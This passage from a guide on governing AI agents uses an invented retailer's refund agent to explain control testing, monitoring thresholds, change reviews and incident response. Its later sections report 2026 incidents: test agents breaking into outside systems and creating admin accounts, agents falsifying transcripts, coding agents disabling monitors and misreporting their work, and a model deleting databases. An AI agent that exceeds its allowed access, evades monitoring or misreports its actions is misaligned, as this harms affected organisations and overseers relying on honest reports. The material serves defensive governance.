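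| Is it switched on? | Read the setting in the live payment system, for every route the agent can pay through | Count last month's recorded checks and see how the staff chose the refunds |
| Does it work? | Try $201, then two payments of $195 | Have a colleague recheck 50 refunds without seeing the first result |

A-1 passed the last test recorded in the register, but that test covered only the third question. The outsider might point out that a customer with two accounts can collect $200 on each. The payment system would be working as its engineers intended, so trying $201 every month would never reveal the problem.

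The second question is the easiest to answer and probably also the easiest to forget. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) uses the term "policy drift" for rules that a firm has documented but not carried through to its agents' instructions, tools and running software. Suppose the retailer lets the agent pay refunds as store credit, but the cap applies only to card payments. Every document still describes a $200 cap, and anyone who tests it with a card payment will find that the cap works.

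For the third question, IMDA advises testing in an environment as close as possible to the real one, while weighing this against the risk of giving an agent real tools too early. The retailer can test the cap in its live payment system with a made-up customer whose bank account belongs to the retailer, so that the money returns to the retailer if the cap fails.

City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, used a more elaborate test on an internal agent that answers staff's questions about the business. Its main worry was that the agent would disclose information to people who weren't authorised to see it. According to IMDA, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against four areas of the business. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and approached forbidden topics gradually over several messages, for example by using a property account to ask about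 a hotel's revenue. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether it would correct them.

Knovel then compared the restricted account's answers with those that authorised accounts received. This step is the most worth copying, because an agent that refuses to look up a figure may still make one up. The comparison lets the firm distinguish a leak, in which the restricted account receives the real revenue figure, from an invented figure.

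### How much a clean result shows

Suppose testers send the retailer's message filter 300 different messages that reveal another customer's details, and it stops them all. If the filter missed 1 percent of such messages, the chance of it stopping all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that it misses less than about 1 percent. When the filter misses none, dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly this bound, so 30 tests give about 10 percent and 3,000 give about 0.1 percent.

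One miss in the 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent. The testers would need about 470 tests in total, with no second miss, to bring it back to 1 percent. Even 1 percent may be too high for a control that has to work on every payment, because at that rate it would fail on 190 of the 19,000 made each month.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the testers wrote 30 messages and reworded each one ten times, and the rewording never affected the result, they effectively have 30 tests and a bound of 10 percent. The result also applies only to the conditions they tested. Testing 300 messages in English provides very little evidence about messages in Tamil, or about the model in use next month if it changes.

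A software rule needs fewer tests because it gives the same answer to the same input, so trying $201 three hundred times adds almost nothing to trying it once. Testers should focus on awkward cases, such as a payment of exactly $200, a refund in another currency or two payments in the same second. Controls that depend on a model need hundreds of tests, and IMDA advises repeating these with the same inputs and with small variations.

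### How long a failure can go unnoticed

A control that fails silently stays broken until a test catches it. If the retailer tests every 13 weeks, the failure will last six to seven weeks on average, and 13 weeks at worst. The table shows how many payments the refund agent sends during a failure of average length.

| Frequency of tests | Average time before the test | Automatic payments in that time |
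|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | Six to seven weeks | 28,500 |
| Monthly | Two weeks | 9,500 |
| Weekly | Three to four days | 2,200 |
| Daily | 12 hours | 310 |

These figures assume that the first test after a failure always finds it. If each test has a 50% chance of finding the failure, the average wait under quarterly tests triples to about 20 weeks, or 85,500 payments. A weak test that runs often can therefore take at least as long to find a failure as a good one that runs less often.

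Suppose the broken control normally stops one mistaken $40 payment for every 100 that go out. Its failure costs an average of $11,400 with quarterly tests and $3,800 with monthly tests. Monthly testing adds eight half-hour tests a year, and those four hours are clearly worth it even if the control fails only once in five years.

Software can run some tests daily, including the attempt to send $201. If a test stops running, the list of failures is empty, just as it is when the test passes. An alert should therefore go out when a result is missing as well as when a test fails.

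### Indicators and warning levels

Some signs that controls are weakening appear between tests, and a firm can count them automatically from its register, login system and payment logs. For each count, the retailer sets a warning level, at which someone investigates, and an action level, at which something has to change.

| Indicator | Family | Warning level | Action level | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
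| Controls without an owner | Governance | One | One for ten working days | Chief operating officer |
| Exceptions past their end date | Governance | One | One for a week | Finance director for the cap; head of risk for the rest |
| Overdue tests and reviews | Process | One, by a week | One, by a month | Head of risk |
| Permissions unused for 90 days | Agent | One | One still in place two weeks later | Security lead |
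| Payments that the system blocked | Agent | None in a day, or more than 20 | More than 50 in a day | Product manager and on-call service manager |

Suppose the payment system blocks an average of ten of the agent's attempts a day. If the attempts were independent, more than 20 blocks in a day would occur by chance less than once a year, and a day with none about once in 60 years. A high count might mean that a customer has found a way to manipulate the agent. A count of zero is easier to overlook. It might mean that somebody has switched off the cap or that payments now take another route, but it could also mean that a new model passes large claims to staff more reliably.

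Having two levels limits the disruption from false alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a similar arrangement for banks' agents. Their system compares an agent's recent written reasoning with a baseline from its validation. If the difference is moderate, a person reviews a sample. If it exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or persists, the agent is taken offline. They argue that a single threshold would either shut down healthy agents too often or catch faulty ones too late.

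The simulation also shows how easily a firm can set a warning threshold wrongly. A threshold calculated by comparing two large halves of the baseline triggered warnings for about 90 percent of the most important agents, although nothing about them had changed. This happened because the live system compared the baseline with a much smaller recent sample, which varied more. Matching the sample sizes solved the problem. The agents and their reasoning were artificial, so the simulation doesn't show that the method would catch real faults.

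The retailer could make the same mistake with refunds if it applied a warning level meant for its monthly sample of 1,000 to a weekly sample of 100. The product manager would get frequent false alarms and soon stop reading them.

IMDA suggests basing the response to an alert on its severity, so that minor alerts wait for a scheduled review and serious ones halt the agent until a person has looked into them. It also advises preventing anyone from deleting the records of an agent's failures, which matters most when the person who receives the alert would be embarrassed by it.

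### Which changes trigger a new review

IMDA sorts the triggers for a review into technical changes (such as a new model or tool), business changes, signs of poor performance and new legal requirements. The table lists the retailer's planned changes.

| What changes | Example | Depth of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier offers a newer model | All standard tests, release in stages and a new estimate of residual risk |
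| Prompt | A sentence about late parcels | Agreement of the process owner and all standard tests |
| Tool | Refunds as store credit | Security review, and tests of every limit on the new route |
| Permission | Editing delivery addresses | New risk score, and an end date if the need is temporary |
| Data source | Stock records move to a new system | Tests of every decision and control that uses those records |
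| Volume | 25 percent more payments than the board assumed | New calculation of expected losses and limits |
| Purpose | Handling exchanges | A new request, from the first step |

Prompt changes are the hardest to classify. IMDA gives a refined prompt as an example of a minor change that needs only a light review, while Narayanan and Nagaraj would put every prompt change through the full set of validation tests. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much review it needs. Replacing "purchase" with "delivery" in the refund agent's instructions could affect thousands of customers. The retailer should run all its automated tests after every edit, since they take little effort, and reserve human review for edits that change who gets money or what the agent may do.

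The retailer also has to know when a change has happened. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest giving each approved prompt a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt's text, which changes if anybody edits even one character. Every time the agent starts work, software compares the running prompt's hash with the approved one and suspends the agent if they differ. This check takes little computing power and doesn't depend on anyone remembering to report an edit.

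A change to one agent can affect others. In the simulation, 17 agents passed work to one another, and when one failed, the system blocked the six that depended on it directly or indirectly and let the other ten continue. The refund agent relies on the fraud-checking agent in a similar way, so the retailer should retest both when it changes either. The inventory's list of connected agents shows which agents to retest.

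### Periodic validation and the supplier's silent update

Much of the established practice for checking a model after launch comes from banks. In 2011, US regulators' guidance SR 11-7 called for independent validation, ongoing monitoring and comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that this approach implicitly assumes a validated model gives stable outputs until the next review. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) says the approach also treats each model as working in isolation and judges it on historical data.

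A traditional credit scorecard fits these assumptions fairly well because its formula stays the same until the bank changes it, but an agent on a rented model doesn't fit them. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a supplier's update isn't a change event inside the firm, so it doesn't trigger the firm's own change procedure. The inventory will still list the agent as validated. If the supplier changes the model every three months and the retailer tests it once a year, the test results apply to the running model for at most a quarter of the year.

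The old guidance also called for monitoring, so the criticism is a little unfair. US regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) allows the timing of validation to depend on how often and how much a model changes. This is more flexible than a fixed calendar, but it depends on the firm knowing when a model has changed.

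The new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", but it says banks should use their general risk practices to choose controls for them. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that the regulators promised to request information "in the near future" about banks' use of such systems. As of 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

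A firm can reduce its exposure to supplier changes by choosing a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and recording when that version will be withdrawn. It can also use software to check daily which version is running. However, the supplier might change a filter or setting without changing the version's name, so the firm also needs to test the agent's behaviour.

The retailer can detect updates that change the agent's decisions by sending it made-up claims every day and blocking the payments. If an update alters the decision on 2 percent of claims, 50 randomly chosen test claims have a 64 percent chance of including at least one affected claim, and 200 have a 98 percent chance. Some of the claims should be new each day, because an unchanged set that misses the affected cases today will miss them tomorrow. The retailer also needs to know how much the agent's decisions vary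 when nothing has changed, or it will mistake ordinary variation for an update.

### Regression tests and gradual release

A regression test repeats cases that the agent has handled correctly before, to find out whether a change has broken anything. IMDA's advice on what to test gives the retailer a starting list:

- **The whole task.** A valid $40 claim ends with one payment of $40 to the right customer.
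- **Policy.** The agent passes a $900 claim to staff, even when the customer writes that a supervisor has already approved it.
- **Tools.** The agent looks up the order before it pays.
- **Errors.** When the payment system takes too long to answer, the agent doesn't pay twice.

The retailer should turn every mistake that reaches a customer into a new test. It should run each test several times, because if a fault appears in one run in ten, a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing it and ten runs have a 35 percent chance. It should also hide some tests from the people who write the prompt. Otherwise, they may adjust the wording until the agent passes the tests they know about without improving on anything else.

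In a test of agents that operate a computer directly, Google and several Singapore agencies found it useful to record each step as well as the result. One agent helped people apply for social assistance and often included personal details that the application didn't need. According to IMDA, the record suggested that the agent sometimes treated these details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it received as information it had to pass on. If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, these two errors need different corrections to the prompt.

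Regression tests can't cover everything customers will do, so organisations should release changes to customers gradually. IMDA suggests limiting the first stage to certain users, tools or systems. GovTech Singapore limited all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. It gave the agents only to its own employees, allowed no connections to outside tools, and barred them from critical systems and those with more sensitive data. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a controlled way to connect approved tools, and ran its own attacks on these protections to find weaknesses.

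The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA described the case in 2026, opens the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to contractors. GovTech also used what it had learned to make safe use easier, for example by letting agents run some commands in an isolated environment without asking a person each time. IMDA gives no figures on problems caught in the first phase, but GovTech's approach was sound because it put the necessary controls in place before widening access.

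For a new model, the retailer could send 5 percent of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one, choosing customers at random so that the two groups are comparable. At that rate, the new version makes 300 payments in about ten days. If staff check all of them and find nothing seriously wrong, the earlier error bound applies. But the retailer learns about some mistakes only from complaints, so each stage should also last longer than customers usually take to complain, which is probably more than ten days.

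The old version has to remain available during the release. Reid and colleagues recommend being able to return to the last state known to work. An organisation can't do this if its supplier withdraws the old model on the day it launches the new one, which is a good reason to ask before signing the contract how long both will be available.

### Narrowing permissions automatically

Some indicators should reduce an agent's permissions without waiting for a person, because the refund agent sends about 625 payments a day. The retailer could set these rules in its payment system:

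| What the software detects | What it does at once | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| An exception reaches its end date | Restores the earlier limit | Finance director |
| The model version or daily test results change unexpectedly | Lowers the cap to $100 | Finance director, after the regression tests |
| The prompt differs from the approved one | Suspends the agent | Product manager and head of customer service |
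| The system blocks more than 50 payments in a day | Holds all the agent's payments | Product manager |

Software can narrow permissions under these rules, but only a person can widen them again, for the same reason that the finance director's deputy may lower the cap but not raise it.

Narayanan and Nagaraj would go further and suspend any agent in the two riskier of their three tiers as soon as its model changes, with no exceptions. That may suit an agent that trades securities, but suspending the retailer's refund agent would give staff 625 more requests a day, or more than 60 hours of work. Lowering the cap to $100 instead would give them about a fifth of that, which a few people from other teams could handle while the tests run.

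Automatic narrowing also lets outsiders disrupt the retailer. Someone could deliberately submit claims that the system will block until it holds every customer's payments. The rule could instead count the customers whose payments it blocks and, if only one customer is responsible, hold only that customer's payments.

Another model can also monitor the agent and read every conversation, which staff couldn't do. IMDA lists this as one option alongside fixed thresholds and statistical checks for unusual behaviour. Such a monitor may share the agent's mistakes, and Reid and colleagues note that models tend to accept an apparent consensus instead of checking it. The monitor's supplier can also change it without notice. The monitor therefore needs its own register entry and regular tests with known bad cases, and the retailer shouldn't let it widen a permission or clear an alert.

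### How safety margins erode

A firm can review every change properly and still end up with an agent that is less safe than anyone intended. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how pressures to save money and effort gradually push an organisation's work towards the boundary of safe performance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way people at NASA came to accept damage to the seals in the booster rockets, partly because earlier flights with damaged seals had returned safely.

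The retailer's cap could change in the same way. Suppose the finance director raises it by 25 percent each quarter, each time because the last increase did no visible harm. After four increases the cap is $488, more than double the original, although nobody proposed raising it that much. A quarter without visible harm is weak evidence that the higher cap is safe, because if a serious fraud happens once in two years on average, about 88 percent of quarters will pass without one.

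This research applies to the owners, reviewers and directors who oversee an agent, since they face the same pressures as anyone else. An agent that saves money every day gives them a steady reason to loosen its limits. The retailer can respond by comparing each proposed limit with the original one as well as the current one, and by requiring a full review after five minor changes, even if each was harmless alone.

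The idea of organisational drift applies to software mostly by analogy. Fatigue and time pressure don't affect a rule in the payment system, which stays the same until somebody changes it. An agent's behaviour can shift, but usually because the model, prompt, memory or data has changed. Reid and colleagues also use "drift" to describe agents adapting to one another until their shared records no longer match the facts. That resembles drift in organisations, but the remedies differ because a lighter workload or a better bonus scheme has no effect on a language model.

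An agent can pick up staff habits through its data. If a refund agent uses past decisions as examples, and staff have been approving late returns, the agent may start approving them too. A review of changes to the returns policy or the prompt would miss this, because neither has changed. A test claim with a late return would be more likely to reveal it.

### A year of tests and reviews

The calendar lists the tests for the refund agent. Changes and alerts can trigger extra reviews at any time, but these don't replace the scheduled reviews, which also catch problems the triggers weren't designed to detect.

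| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Test claims, checks of the prompt and model version, count of blocked payments | Software, with alerts to the product manager |
| Monthly | Tests of the cap, hourly limit, login and message filter; planted claims for reviewers; a practice stop | Control owners, with a colleague running the test where possible |
| Quarterly | Recheck of 50 sampled refunds; reviewers' catch rate; report on overdue tests and exceptions | Financial controller and refunds team leader; head of risk reports to executives |
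| March and September | Rehearsal of what happens when losses reach $15,000 | Finance director and product manager |
| May | Full review of the agent, including all three questions for each control and every change since launch | Product manager, with a challenge from the head of risk |
| June | Review of risk appetite and tolerance | Board |
| October | Decision on limits and temporary staff for Christmas | Board and finance director |
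| Mid-November to mid-January | No planned changes to the agent except urgent repairs | Product manager |
| At least once a year, at a time it chooses | Independent examination of the controls and their tests | Internal audit, reporting to the board |

Internal audit should examine the other tests rather than repeat them. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, internal audit judges whether a bank's risk practices are rigorous and effective and whether people follow the policies, without duplicating the validation work. The guidance excludes agents, but the same division of work suits them well. Auditors can ask for the evidence behind a "passed" result, watch someone rerun the test, and find out what the product manager did about the last three alerts.

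The refund agent has so few controls that auditors can examine them all, but in a firm with a register of 3,000 entries they have to sample. If a fifth of the entries are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one wrong entry about 89 percent of the time. A sample that small can show that the register has a problem, but not how large the problem is. The auditors should choose the entries themselves and give little notice, because an owner with a month to prepare can repair a control that has been broken for months.

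The retailer can stop its own staff from changing the agent over Christmas, but its supplier may still update the model. The retailer therefore needs to keep running the daily test claims through the holidays and assign somebody on the rota to read the results on 25 December.

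## Acting when a control fails

The person who reads the test results on 25 December may find that a control has stopped working. They need to know what they are allowed to do without asking anyone, because the people who normally decide are probably at home and the refund agent pays out about $1,060 an hour on average.

Suppose fraudsters open dozens of accounts with the invented retailer in other people's names. The payment system treats each account as a separate customer, so the cap of $200 per customer doesn't stop them. They begin at ten past midnight on a Saturday in November. An hour later the agent reaches its limit of $3,000 in 60 minutes, and the payment system alerts the product manager, who is asleep, and her deputy, the on-call service manager. By 1.40 the agent has paid 22 false claims of $195 each, a total of $4,290.

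### The procedure

The retailer's procedure has nine steps. Some can overlap, but somebody should save the records before anyone starts repairs.

1. Detect the failure. The on-call service manager looks at the recent payments and can't explain them.
2. Stop or narrow the agent. She stops it at 1.40.
3. Revoke its access. The on-call security engineer cancels the agent's login and the logins of any agents it has started.
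4. Preserve the records. The engineer copies the payment log, the conversations, the prompt and the model version.
5. Undo whatever is still reversible. The financial controller cancels eight payments that the bank hasn't sent yet, which saves $1,560.
6. Tell those affected. The on-call service manager writes to the people whose names the fraudsters used, and tells waiting customers when to expect their refunds.
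7. Find the cause. Engineers discover that the cap counts accounts when it should count people.
8. Change the control or the limit. The engineers repair the cap, and the finance director reviews the hourly limit.
9. Decide on the restart. The product manager restarts the agent on Tuesday, after the payments engineering manager shows her that the repaired cap passes its test.

Revoking access takes more than cancelling one login if an agent can create accounts or start other agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the affected family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down another copy. A firm should therefore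 search its systems for everything created under the agent's identity instead of relying on what staff remember, although it can't search systems it doesn't control.

The agent's own account may be unreliable. The research organisation METR examined the same incident, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The retailer should rely mainly on the payment system's log, which the refund agent can't edit.

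A firm can undo an agent's action only if it has prepared to do so. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes developers' reports that a coding model had deleted files and entire databases without permission. A firm whose agent can delete data needs a backup that the agent's login can't reach, and someone has to practise restoring it.

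### Who holds each power out of hours

| Power | In working hours | Out of hours | If nobody answers within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Product manager | On-call service manager | The payment system holds all the agent's payments |
| Lower the cap | Finance director | Financial controller | The on-call service manager stops the agent instead |
| Cancel logins and save records | Security lead | On-call security engineer | The alert goes to the security lead at home |
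| Tell those affected | Head of customer service | On-call service manager, using a message agreed in advance | The alert goes to the deputy head of customer service |
| Restart the agent | Product manager, once the failed control passes its test | Nobody | The agent stays off |

The on-call service manager also needs a rule for when she isn't sure whether an alert is real. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The retailer can copy this. At the hourly limit, waiting half an hour costs about $1,500, while pausing for a false alarm at night only delays some refunds until morning. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if the people it pages don't respond.

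The product manager will be under pressure to restart the agent. If one of her own decisions contributed to the failure, the head of customer service should also have to agree to the restart. If the repair changes the cap, the finance director should have to agree too.

### Full stop, reduced permissions or added approval

Stopping an agent completely works even when nobody understands the failure, but staff then have to do its work. Handling the refund agent's 625 daily payments would take eight people a full day and cost about $1,900 at $30 an hour. A fault that pays false claims at the hourly limit could cost $72,000 a day, so the retailer should stop the agent. If the agent instead overpays one refund in a hundred by $5, it loses about $30 a day and can keep running while engineers repair it.

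The retailer should therefore keep a list of staff in other teams who can process refunds, and have them do so for a day each year. Stopping some agents can also harm people directly, for example if the agent schedules urgent deliveries of medicine. The firm needs a manual substitute in place before it launches such an agent.

Reducing permissions is less disruptive. If a fault affects only refunds paid as store credit, the retailer can remove that permission and let other refunds continue. But this works only when somebody knows how the failure happens. Lowering the cap to $100 wouldn't have stopped the fraudsters, who would have claimed $95 from each account instead.

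Requiring more human approval lowers the agent's autonomy. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing. Approving every action by the refund agent would take staff as many hours as stopping the agent completely, because approving a payment takes as long as handling the request. Approval is more useful for a small group of doubtful cases. If 20 claims a day come from accounts less than a month old, reviewing them takes two hours a day.

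When the cause is unknown, the retailer should stop the agent before considering the cheaper options. It should also stop the agent after any confirmed disclosure of a customer's address, whatever the cost, because the board has already decided that.

### Three incidents from the summer of 2026

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents entered other organisations' systems during training or testing. The table gives the main dates for three of these incidents.

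| | Unauthorised access | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Main governance failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | 20 July | Early warnings didn't reach the people deciding whether to continue |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July, with one still out of reach | Nobody checked an assumption about the test environment |
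| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Nobody had to tell the victim by a set date |

These were AI developers testing powerful models, often with safeguards deliberately switched off, so their agents were far more dangerous than an agent that pays refunds. But the failings in the last column could happen at any firm.

#### Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. In late May, an internal team noticed prohibited internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test, but the on-call staff advised them that stopping it was unnecessary.

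After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the weakness it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access a day later. Hugging Face independently discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The leaders handling the July outage didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although another team had seen activity on it about six weeks earlier. OpenAI had fixed one weakness and restarted the tests without knowing the whole cause, which is the main danger of narrowing an agent's access too soon.

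OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information, though METR reports that it left out nothing important without saying so. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs, so the account of who knew about the warnings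 comes mainly from OpenAI.

#### Anthropic's test environment

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day. By Friday it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on Thursday 30 July.

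Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. Both companies could have checked the connection before the tests or monitored the logs during them. A retailer and its supplier could have the same misunderstanding about which of them blocks an agent's access to card details.

One of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another continued despite recognising this. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from so few cases. A deployer can't sensibly count an agent's own judgement as the control that stops it.

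#### Medicare

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

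OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent entered it. The prime minister's office learned of the incident four days later.

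Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing the company had waited to notify people because it wanted to learn more of the facts. Kwon now thinks it is better to notify people with partial information. He is right, because Services Australia could have taken the portal offline in August without knowing exactly what the agent had done.

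The refund agent's procedure should therefore set a deadline for the first message, say 24 hours after a reasonable suspicion arises. The message can state what the retailer knows, what it doesn't know and when it will write again. It should go to a named person, who confirms that it arrived. The retailer also needs someone to read its security inbox at weekends, since another company may report a fault in the refund agent.

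### What the companies changed afterwards

OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also moved staff to security and safety work, at what it called "significant cost and delays" to its research. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which one source said about a quarter of the engineers responsible for live systems had moved to security work in August. Anthropic first concentrated on monitoring its tests and checking its partners. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another AI-generated summary, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training.

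| Change | Company | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing tests or training | Both | Very little, since a delayed release can have many causes |
| Moving staff to security | OpenAI | Almost nothing without access to staff records |
| Monitoring models' reasoning before work may resume | OpenAI | Only with access to its systems and logs |
| Clearer rules on who can stop or restart a test | OpenAI | Only if later incident reports say who acted and when |
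| Stricter checks on testing partners | Anthropic | The partners could confirm them |
| Notifying affected organisations sooner | OpenAI | Those organisations can compare the dates |

Outsiders would need much more access to judge the rest. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

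By December 2026 there was little published evidence on whether these changes work, and most of it came from OpenAI. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports OpenAI's statement that real-time monitoring had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but one quick notification doesn't show that later ones will be quick.

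The promise is also a little unclear. On 6 October Kwon said that OpenAI would notify organisations even before it fully understood an incident. Nine days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, another executive said that OpenAI notified them once it was confident that it had identified an incident. The executive gave no deadline, and a company could take weeks to become confident.

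Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that on 3 October one of OpenAI's coding agents switched off a monitor's warnings, and that on 6 October another removed monitoring from code it was moving and then gave a false account of what it had done. OpenAI detected each incident on the day it happened, which suggests that detection had improved since the spring. But neither was severe enough under its rules to trigger an automatic stop. OpenAI has since enabled its automated reviewer to halt work when an agent tries to disable monitoring. Any firm that grades its alerts should put the loss of a monitor in the top grade, because it can't tell how serious anything else is while the monitor is off.

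OpenAI published these two events on 20 October. In a September email, an Australian official quoted news reports that OpenAI aims to publish incidents within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need minor investigation. Counting from the day of each event, OpenAI took at most 12 business days to publish the first and 10 to publish the second. Outsiders can check these times without OpenAI's help, but only for the incidents it publishes.

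### How the failure changes the refund agent's register

After the retailer cancels eight payments, the fraud has cost it $2,730. Ordinary mistakes cost another $7,600, bringing the month's total to $10,330, above the board's risk appetite of $10,000. The finance director and the head of customer service must therefore either accept the extra risk for at most 30 days or have the agent's limits tightened.

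The register changes too:

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A-1: cap on payments without approval | $200 per account in 30 days; last test passed | $200 per person, matching accounts by card and address; new test with two accounts that share a card |
| A-2: hourly limit | $3,000 at all times | $3,000 by day and $1,000 between midnight and six |
| A-5: stopping the agent | No entry | On-call service manager stops it within 30 minutes of an unexplained alert; practice stop each month |
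| P-3: telling those affected | No entry | Named contacts and prepared messages; a colleague checks the contacts each quarter |

With the new overnight limit, the agent could have paid out at most $2,000 in the 90 minutes before the stop, compared with $6,000 under the old one. Matching accounts by address will sometimes treat two members of a family as one person. If the matching wrongly holds one payment in 200, staff get 95 more cases a month, which take nearly ten hours.

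The head of risk should find out why nobody had tested the cap with two accounts, and whether the retailer's other four paying agents have the same weakness. She should also keep the failed result in the register's history so that the next owner knows why the test uses a shared card.

### Counting near misses

A near miss occurs when a control fails but no harm follows, either because another control worked or by luck. For example, a reviewer might approve a false $900 claim that the warehouse happens to notice before the money goes out. If the payment system blocks a $900 payment that the agent tried to make, the cap has worked, so the retailer counts the event as a blocked payment rather than a near miss.

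For each event, the retailer should record how many controls remained to prevent harm. If none remained, it should investigate as thoroughly as if it had lost the money. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have warranted such an investigation because the agents were already acting beyond the limits of their test, even though nobody outside the company had reported any damage.

The retailer should report near misses as a rate as well as a count. Twelve near misses in a month with 19,000 payments is a rate of 6.3 per 10,000. Eighteen in December, with 38,000 payments, is 4.7 per 10,000, so the count rose while the rate fell. Neither figure should affect anyone's bonus, because staff can lower both by reporting fewer near misses.

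A second search can show roughly how many near misses go unreported. Suppose staff report 12 in a month, and an auditor who hasn't seen those reports searches the logs and finds 10. If four of the auditor's 10 are also in the staff reports, staff reported 40 percent of what the auditor found. If they reported the same share of all near misses, there were about 30, and the retailer has found 18 of them. The true total is probably higher, because obvious events are more likely to turn up in both searches.

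### What published incidents leave out

Published incidents are the ones somebody noticed and disclosed. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look, and the two victims it could initially reach hadn't noticed anything. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

Companies also choose what to publish. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers pieced it together from roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. Formal reporting rules may not cover such behaviour either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case didn't fit neatly into any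 category in the European Union's code of practice, and that reports under the code go to authorities rather than the public. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, but for incidents found in its continuing review, it lets each organisation decide whether to be named.

Comparing companies by their number of published incidents is risky because the count depends on how many incidents each company notices and discloses. Suppose two suppliers each have 20 incidents in a year. One notices 80 percent and publishes them all, so the public sees 16. The other notices 20 percent and publishes half of those, so the public sees two. The second supplier looks eight times safer, although it is less likely to catch the next failure. Searching for incidents is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and few deployers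 could afford even a small fraction of that.

A firm choosing a supplier should ask how the supplier looks for incidents, how much it has searched and how soon it tells those affected. Anthropic's account is useful because it includes the number of test runs the company reviewed. Six of the 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access, about one in 23,500. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two developers' disclosures within nine days don't establish an industry pattern. The disclosures also can't show how often agents fail at companies that haven't looked for incidents.

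## External audit, legal duties and evidence that governance works

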